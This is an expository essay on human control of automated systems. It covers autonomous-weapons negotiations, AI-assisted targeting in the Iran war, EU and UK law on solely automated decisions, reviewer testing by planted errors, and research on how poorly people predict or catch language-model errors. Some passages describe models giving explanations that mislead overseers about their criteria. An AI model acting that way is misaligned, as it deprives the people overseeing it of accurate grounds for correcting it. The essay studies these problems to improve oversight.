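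At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, governments did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, but gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument whose legal form they will decide later, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia objected to both the procedure and new law.

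*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Because the expert group also works by consensus, the states that removed predictability from the text in September can keep it out of the next one.

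### Soldiers and ordinary weapons are unpredictable too

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders have never been able to predict much. An officer who sends a platoon into a village doesn't know whom the soldiers will shoot. Some will panic or mistake a farmer for a fighter, and a few may want revenge for a friend. A weapon that has passed thousands of tests might well be easier to predict than a frightened soldier who hasn't slept for two days. Russia makes a similar argument that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

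An autonomous weapon differs from a soldier under orders because the soldier can judge the situation on arrival. The officer doesn't need to foresee whether a particular man will surrender, because the soldier facing him can see his hands go up, and the law requires that soldier to stop shooting. Once an autonomous weapon is activated, nobody may be in a position to make that judgement, so whoever activates it has to foresee situations that an officer can leave to the soldiers on the spot. Software errors can also spread further, since a fault in a target profile affects every weapon that carries it, while one soldier's bad judgement usually affects one patrol.

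Existing weapons support the objection only up to a point. A missile can miss, but its user chooses the target and when to fire, and the law already forbids weapons whose effects users can't limit. Most states gave up anti-personnel mines after deciding that fences and timers weren't enough to control them, rather than accepting the mines' unpredictability because other weapons were unpredictable too.

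An autonomous weapon may sometimes be more predictable than a human. An automatic gun defending a warship on the open sea encounters few things it could mistake for a missile, and a sailor aiming by hand would probably do worse. The duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm could favour the machine there. In a crowded town, a soldier's ability to notice the unexpected matters much more. A fair comparison therefore has to be between two ways of carrying out the same attack in the same place.

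### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to InternetUA, the Washington Post reported that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day. The two figures are similar, but one counts targets struck and the other counts targets identified. Forces may strike targets that the software didn't find and leave alone some that it did.

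Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web. If so, Maven was not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition or the one in the UN draft, and the proposed bans on unpredictable weapons would not have applied to it. That makes Maven a harder case. Someone could know which building a missile would hit, and approve the strike, before anyone fired.

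A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That seems far too fast for one team to review each target seriously, but several teams may have worked in parallel. Twenty teams would have had about 29 minutes for each target, and a hundred teams about 2 hours and 24 minutes. Staff may also have checked some targets before the war began. We therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether people exercised control. But serious review at this pace requires many experienced reviewers, and if there are only a few, they have little time for doubtful cases.

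One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek reported that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

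The reported causes would point to different failures of control. If the intelligence was out of date, the operators may have correctly predicted where the missile would hit but not who was inside the building. In that case, a recent photograph might have saved the children, but making the weapon or the software more predictable would not have. If someone ignored a warning, the necessary information existed but either didn't reach the person who could have stopped the strike or didn't persuade them to stop it.

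Over-reliance on AI would mean that a person approved the target without really checking it. People tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it. This is called automation bias, and the UN draft of December 2025 asked states to reduce it as far as possible. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary can do little more than confirm it, like the loan officer who confirms a score. To catch a school mislabelled as a military building, the reviewer needs an independent source, such as fresh imagery or a list of protected sites, and enough time to consult it.

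To establish whether people controlled the strike, an investigator would therefore need to know how old the intelligence was, what the reviewer could see besides the system's recommendation, how long the review lasted, and how often reviewers rejected a target. A reviewer who never rejects a target may have excellent software or may have stopped scrutinizing the recommendations, and the investigator can distinguish the two only by comparing the approved targets with what was actually there.

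## Automated decisions about people: does a human decide?

A reviewer who approves every target a system proposes takes part in the attack but may not be deciding anything. The same doubt arises when software scores people and an employee signs off on the loan, job offer or benefit payment. Under data protection law, the question is whether a human made the decision, not whether anyone could have foreseen the software's output.

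### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

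An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. If the word "solely" were read literally, an organisation could avoid the rules on automated decisions by paying a clerk to click "confirm".

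According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Spanish regulator looks at whether reviewers can change the outcome, understand the system's limits, are free from pressure, and have enough time and information. A Dutch consultation paper, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), takes "solely" automated to mean without meaningful human intervention. The guidance that followed in July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

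The Dutch requirement would give the loan officer independent reasons to doubt a score, such as a letter from the applicant's new employer. But an officer can have authority, training, information and time, and still confirm every score without opening a file. The regulators' criteria list what reviewers need, but someone has to look at how reviewers decide to find out whether they use it.

### When the score is the decision

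In the leading case on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU based its ruling on a pattern of decisions. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

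The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed and held that, in the circumstances of this case, calculating the credit score was itself the decision. It found that the conditions of Article 22 were met. The term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a credit score, the calculation was automated profiling, and the score affected the applicant significantly because the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

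The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If the lender were the only one making a decision, applicants could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which hadn't decided anything, and could not get one from the lender, which generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the company that can give an explanation. It also means that SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 to produce such scores. The Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

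The Court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score, or what share of cases counts as "almost all". A lender that refuses 99 of every 100 low-scoring applicants is clearly covered, and one that refuses 70 after checking their bank statements probably isn't. National courts have wide discretion over cases in between.

### A predictable score and a predictable officer

Suppose a bank refuses every applicant who scores below 600, and its officers know the simple scoring formula so well that they can calculate each score before the computer does. This system would do very well by the standards for autonomous weapons, because its users know exactly what it will do. But predictability makes no difference under Article 22 of the GDPR, because no human decides if the officers always follow the score.

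The officer's predictability is what matters here. If an outsider can nearly always predict the officer's decision from the score alone, there is reason to suspect that the officer adds nothing. But an officer who can't predict or explain a score may still be the one who decides, by reading the file and refusing to follow a score that doesn't fit it.

However, a predictable officer may still be exercising judgment. Imagine two officers who each agree with the model 99 times in 100. One reads every file carefully and agrees because the model is good, while the other never opens a file. An outsider can predict both equally well. To tell them apart, an examiner could change the score on a file and leave the rest the same. The careful officer's answer would still depend mostly on the file, but the other's would change with the score. This applies the tracking test to a person instead of a machine,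 and the difference can be measured in bits.

The Court in SCHUFA had no such experiment and inferred from the pattern of refusals that the lender depended on the score. That inference is reasonable if the low-scoring applicants varied a lot in other ways, since a lender who looked at those differences would presumably have accepted some of the applicants. The same pattern would be weaker evidence of dependence if the score were almost always right.

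### Explaining the score

If a machine has made the decision, the person affected has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency sent her information that seemed to show very good credit, and said that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. She couldn't connect that answer with the refusal.

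An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that she had a right to an explanation, but of a different kind. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can see which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. In a case like hers, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

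An applicant might learn, for instance, that she would have passed with one missed payment instead of three. She can then predict what the model would do with a slightly different file. This is useful if two of the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, because correcting the record will probably get her the contract. But she can't predict how the model would treat a very different applicant.

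Explanations like this help the applicant contest an automated decision, but they don't make it a human one. They may also help a reviewer, though experiments with clinicians have found that simple explanations can make people trust a faulty model more.

The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Austrian law excluded trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule, which the Court held a country may not do.

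### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, interprets this in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, which went out for consultation and will inform a statutory code of practice (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

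The new wording puts the regulators' test into the statute, but whether a human decides has smaller legal consequences than in the EU. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains that organisations may make significant decisions automatically, subject to restrictions, the most important of which concern sensitive data such as health records. They must also provide safeguards, including ways for people to contest a decision and have a human intervene. A British lender therefore has less to lose than an EU lender by admitting that nobody reviews its refusals, and less reason to employ someone just to confirm them.

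An organisation that does claim human involvement has to meet strict criteria. In the ICO's view, the reviewer should:

- be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to alter it;
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision;
- do this for every person affected, before the decision takes effect.

Spot checks aren't enough, because the people whose cases nobody checks get an automated decision. Designing the system doesn't count as deciding someone's case, since the designers finish their work long before anyone applies.

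The law on weapons differs on this last point, because a commander can meet most of the legal duties before launch by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. The ICO accepts human decisions made in advance only when the system applies simple rules. If a business decides which payment cards it takes and the till rejects the others, the till is only applying a human's decision. But if a lettings platform uses people's rental history and behaviour to work out whether they may rent an expensive property, it is evaluating them, so the system makes the decision.

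The bank with the cut-off at 600 falls between these examples. Its managers chose the number and know that everyone below it will be refused. But they didn't judge any of the applicants, and the score is the same kind of evaluation that the lettings platform makes, so on the ICO's reasoning the refusals are automated.

One of the ICO's examples is less strict than its criteria. A clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO says this is meaningful human involvement. The example would be more convincing if the manager had also asked the employee for an explanation, or had sometimes decided not to issue a warning.

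### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions and unexpected performance, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

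Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act requires some foresight, because nobody can notice unexpected performance without knowing what to expect. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a human to make each decision. An employee who watches a dashboard and can stop the system might satisfy it, even if every refusal still counted as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Conversely, a conscientious officer might decide every case personally but be unable to tell that the model had begun to malfunction. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws say too little about the quality of oversight and how overseers fit into their organisations.

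*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes cases where oversight failed for such reasons. It comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. It offers no legal interpretation, but it shows that a formal power to override can mean little in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or even banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

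In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits, but their employer set targets that rewarded them for the number of notices they issued. They had the power to stop a wrong demand, and presumably often the knowledge, but they also had an incentive to let it through.

The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a process is automated, and add safeguards, when reviewers rely heavily on a system's suggestions. It does not say that such systems legally make the decision. It also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that people often install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator can't verify each step in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

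### Proposed changes to both laws

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One would have made clear that organisations may automate a decision when the conditions of Article 22 are met, even if a human could have made it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, thought this would weaken the article. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) welcomed a compromise text from the member states that dropped the change.

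The member states went through five such texts between January and June, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). They agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, lists changes on sensitive data, AI training and cookies, but none to Article 22. Parliament still had to settle its own position before it could negotiate with the Council, and the existing Article 22 applies until they change it.

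Changes to the AI Act have moved faster. Its high-risk rules, including Article 14, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. On 13 May 2026 the member states confirmed a compromise with Parliament that covers the high-risk obligations and the timetable, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Council of the EU was due to approve the compromise on 29 June.

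### What an override rate can't show

None of these laws specifies how to check whether a reviewer actually reviews the outputs. The obvious statistic is the override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That might mean the officers relied on it blindly, or that it was usually right.

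Suppose a reviewer at a bank looks at 1,000 refusals and overturns five. The override rate is 0.5 percent. If all five overturned refusals were indeed wrong, this rate is the product of two unknown numbers:

override rate = share of refusals that are wrong × share of wrong refusals that the reviewer catches

Very different situations give the same result:

| | Wrong refusals in 1,000 | Overturned | Left standing |
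|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, alert reviewer | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Poor model, reviewer in the habit of confirming | 100 | 5 | 95 |

If a bank set its reviewers a target for overrides, the override rate would become less informative, because reviewers could meet the target by overturning refusals at random. A high override rate isn't reassuring either. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that a system which needs frequent correction shouldn't be used until its developers have fixed it.

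The bank can separate the two unknowns by planting errors. It invents 50 applicants who clearly qualify for a loan, marks each as refused by the model, and mixes their files with the real ones. If the reviewer overturns 10 of the 50 refusals, the detection rate is 20 percent.

If the reviewer is equally good at catching the model's real mistakes, the five overturned refusals are about a fifth of the total, so there were about 25 wrong refusals (5 / 0.2) and 20 of them still stand. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted files, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percent. That would put the number of wrong refusals between about 15 and 45, even before allowing for chance in the five real cases.

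The reviewer overturned 20 percent of the planted refusals but only 0.5 percent of the real ones, so the planted files were 40 times as likely to be overturned. Someone who never opened a file couldn't have produced that difference. Overturning a fifth of all refusals at random would also have caught about 10 planted errors, but it would have reversed around 200 real refusals too. The reviewer evidently looks at some files, or at some part of each file, but misses most of the errors.

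The bank also needs to know which errors the reviewer missed. Perhaps 10 of the planted files contained a payslip that contradicted the income in the application, and the reviewer caught all 10. The errors in the other 40 might be ones that could be found only by calling the employer, which the reviewer had no time to do. The detection rate would still be 20 percent, but the bank would need to give the reviewer more time per file rather than find a more attentive one.

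### Objections to planting errors

Planting errors costs money. If each review takes 10 minutes, 50 extra files take more than eight hours to review, and someone has to write them convincingly. A large lender can easily afford this, and can reuse mistakes found in earlier appeals. A small lender might plant only 10 errors, but if its reviewer caught two, the true share of errors the reviewer catches could be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent. To narrow that range, the lender could collect results over a year or combine those of several reviewers, though an average can hide one person who catches nothing.

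A more serious worry is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and that reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual. People also tend to become less alert when errors are rare, so adding 50 of them may raise the detection rate the bank wants to measure. Airport security has partly dealt with this by making the test permanent, so that any increase in alertness it causes also lasts. Scanners show screeners fictional threats at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed one.

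Permanent testing doesn't show whether the planted errors resemble the real ones. To check this, the bank can have a second person re-examine a random sample of the refusals the reviewer confirmed, without seeing the first decision. If about 20 wrong refusals remain among the 995, a sample of 200 should contain about four. If it contains 15, the real errors are much more common than the bank estimated from the planted ones, probably because they are harder to see.

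A low detection rate alone shouldn't settle a legal case, because the test measures how well a human decides, while Article 22 concerns whether a human decides at all. A hard-working officer with poor judgement may miss 40 errors out of 50 and still make every decision. A low rate is stronger evidence that no human decided when the errors were obvious. If an applicant's file contains proof of a high income, no debts and a perfect payment record, an officer who confirms the refusal probably hasn't read it. A high detection rate is strong evidence that the reviewer can and does change the outcome.

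The test can also harm real people if the bank runs it carelessly. The bank must not test the reviewer by changing a real applicant's approval to a refusal, since at a 20 percent detection rate four out of five such applicants would lose their loans. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only when this doesn't affect individuals or make the operators perform worse. Invented applicants meet the first condition, though real ones may wait slightly longer while the reviewer reads the extra files. Reviewers who suspect that every odd file is a test may also overturn correct refusals, so the bank has to track those mistakes too.

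Reviewers may object to being tested in secret. The bank can tell them that it plants errors without saying which files contain them, and use the results to look for causes such as workload or missing documents before it blames anyone. It also has to keep a list of the planted files and remove them all before it acts on its decisions. If it made them by altering old applications and leaves one in by mistake, it could send a refusal letter to a real address.

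## How well people foresee and correct AI outputs

A bank can plant errors to measure how many mistakes its own reviewer catches. Researchers have tested the same ability in a few thousand people, with mostly discouraging results. They have also tested how well people guess where a system will fail, which people need to do before there is anything to review.

### Guessing where a model will succeed

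People decide which tasks to give a language model partly by generalising from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, on subjects from law to arithmetic.

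For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to learn. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, the model correctly distinguished them about 81 percent of the time. It also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

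The models were less consistent. Meta's Llama-2 70B solved a problem about consumer spending but then got a simple sum wrong. It tracked the players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. Seeing the first answer in each pair made participants more confident that the model would get the second right.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their answers would match people's expectations. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50 percent likely to be right. But it came last, with 0.379, for a user who needs to be 99 percent sure, because its successes made people overconfident. This second ranking is fragile because the best model scored only 0.392, the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the expectations came from the small model imitating the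 participants.

The argument behind the ranking still holds. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its owner asks it nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. Its owner sees the advanced answers, assumes it can do all of mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. A third of its answers will be wrong, although it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

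A cautious user might stick to easy questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this works. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families additions, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and text-editing tasks, with 15 prompt wordings for each type of task. They graded each item's difficulty by how often people expected to get it wrong.

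The models made more mistakes on harder items, so people's sense of difficulty was some guide to errors. But Zhou and colleagues found almost no range of easy items on which a model was reliably right. GPT-4 came closest, on science questions. The newer models had improved mostly on hard items, and they tended to give plausible wrong answers where older models had produced non-answers. The models also didn't decline to answer more often as the questions got harder, so users got little warning of errors.

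These models are now several generations old. The study also left out models that use tools or reason at length, and a calculator would fix the addition errors. Even so, anyone who judged current models by their programming would overestimate them on some other tasks. Current models can complete very long programming tasks, but when the testing organisation METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

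A single successful trial can also make an unreliable model look like one of the best. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) compared twelve models on a medical assessment task, with three runs each. Several were flawless in the runs they finished but failed completely on at least one other.

### What a model's explanation adds

Users can ask a model to explain its answer in the hope of learning how it will behave next time. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging explanations by whether they let a reader infer the model's answers to other questions, and whether those inferences are right.

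In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how the model would answer the follow-up. Then they saw the model's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. The study used 50 starting questions, each with seven follow-ups.

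Explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The results table covers 700 predictions in each round, so the gain in accuracy amounts to 14 more correct predictions and could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may come from having a second look. On follow-ups that reversed an assumption in the original question, volunteers who had the explanation were right 40 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Hong and Roth also describe people abandoning a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

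Newer models give a more favourable result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one pair, for example, two heart patients might differ only in age and cholesterol. A predictor saw the model's answer for the first patient and guessed its answer for the second, once with the model's explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

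gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 30 percent, because errors fall by 0.09 / 0.30. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own criteria.

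But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. An overseer who had believed the explanation would have expected it to go straight on again, and would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

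That study used AI models as predictors, which limits what it implies for human overseers. Hong and Roth had also tested two AI judges on their questions. Explanations improved the judges' accuracy by about 15 and 31 points on average, and the volunteers' by 2. The judges agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60 percent of the time. Explanations may therefore help a monitoring program more than they help the person in charge of it.

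Explanations can't remove all of the uncertainty, because the model might answer differently on another run. For one of the 18 models, Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved only 78 percent of the possible gain. The explanation can also change between runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so one answer with one explanation is weak evidence of how a model decides.

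### Catching a mistake

Governments often rely on people to catch algorithmic errors they couldn't foresee. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Green argued that such policies can do harm, because a faulty algorithm looks more acceptable when a human is supposed to be watching it. He wanted agencies to show that their oversight works before they rely on it.

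In their second experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' outputs were correct, and the results depended heavily on the task. Participants seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to many of the anagrams, which are much easier to check than to solve because anyone can count the letters in a proposed word. In the other three subjects, they often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could see were hard. Most participants weren't experts, so a chemist would presumably do better on the chemistry questions.

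Professionals also have trouble when the error is a bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it came from the fair system. They were not rubber-stamping, since they rejected almost half of the recommendations, and an auditor who looked only at the override rate would probably have been impressed. But their rejections didn't remove the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, though their own prejudices still affected them. EU Policy Lab (2025), a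 unit of the same centre, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. This is a problem with what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and better information about the system wouldn't solve it. The interviews also showed that people need guidance on when to override the system.

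A University of Washington experiment found even more deference. The 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and the candidates' names and affiliations signalled their race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the researchers simulated the AI's advice to control how biased it was. Participants followed biased recommendations about 90 percent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

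As with Kozlovski's equally suitable applicants, no single shortlist of three is wrong here, so a reviewer has nothing to object to. The bias exists only in the pattern across many shortlists. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) found that people rarely notice such patterns without help. In the study, 294 participants played hiring managers and got advice that favoured either men or women. Only eight detected the bias, and participants followed the advice 70 percent of the time when candidates had comparable qualifications.

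The advice also affected participants after it stopped. In a final round without AI, participants who had received no explanations showed the same bias as the AI, while those who had been told what would have changed each recommendation showed the opposite bias. The explanations evidently affected participants' decisions, but didn't produce the unbiased ones an employer wants.

In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations. Making the system fairer helped in the European experiment, and easy checking helped with the anagrams. For a hiring system, the equivalent of easy checking would be a regular table of who was shortlisted, by sex and race, because someone reviewing a single case can't work out those totals.

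### Tasks that take a person a day

In all these experiments, people judged one output at a time, but agents increasingly work through long tasks between instructions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, estimates that the best public models can handle tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. The agent may finish much sooner, but whoever assigns a task that long has still delegated more than three working days of decisions, most of which nobody will look at.

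The trend is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the human testers took. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the estimate anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

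METR's measure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A supervisor who knows only the length of such a task can therefore predict the outcome no better than the toss of a coin. To be more confident, the supervisor has to assign shorter tasks. How much shorter depends on how errors arise. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every hour's worth of work, the numbers would be:

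| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

Real agents don't fail at a constant rate. They recover from some errors, and some tasks contain a step they always fail. Still, the table shows that an agent that can do a 27-hour task may be far from reliable enough to be left alone for 27 hours.

### Do errors become more random as tasks get longer?

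A supervisor can learn to expect an error that recurs. If a model always misreads dates in the American format, someone will notice and check the dates. An error that appears in one run and not in the next is harder to anticipate. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how the balance between these two kinds of error changes as models reason for longer. The title comes from a theory that more intelligent beings behave less coherently.

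They ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. What they call error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. To see how this works, write each answer as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error as squared distance. Suppose that A is the right answer:

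| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, B and C a quarter each | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 62.5% |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The main models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and repaired software. Across these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

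Difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and incoherence, since models reason for longer on hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared runs of the same question. Errors in the longer half of the runs were noticeably more incoherent than those in the shorter half, while accuracy was about the same. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for most of them, which fits this explanation.

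Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

The paper concludes more broadly that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. The measurements support this only weakly. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model improves, as the last row of the table shows. A model can also vary its answers while pursuing one goal, just as Kasparov could play different openings and still try to win. And most of the tasks had clear right answers, which left little room for a wrong goal to appear. Hägele and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that bias could dominate where developers specify the training objective badly.

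If errors vary between runs, a supervisor learns less about the next run from watching one, but comparing several runs becomes a good way to catch mistakes. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of runs, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. A company can compare several versions of an analysis or a draft contract before using one, but this check comes too late when an agent has already sent emails.

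### Incidents that testing didn't anticipate

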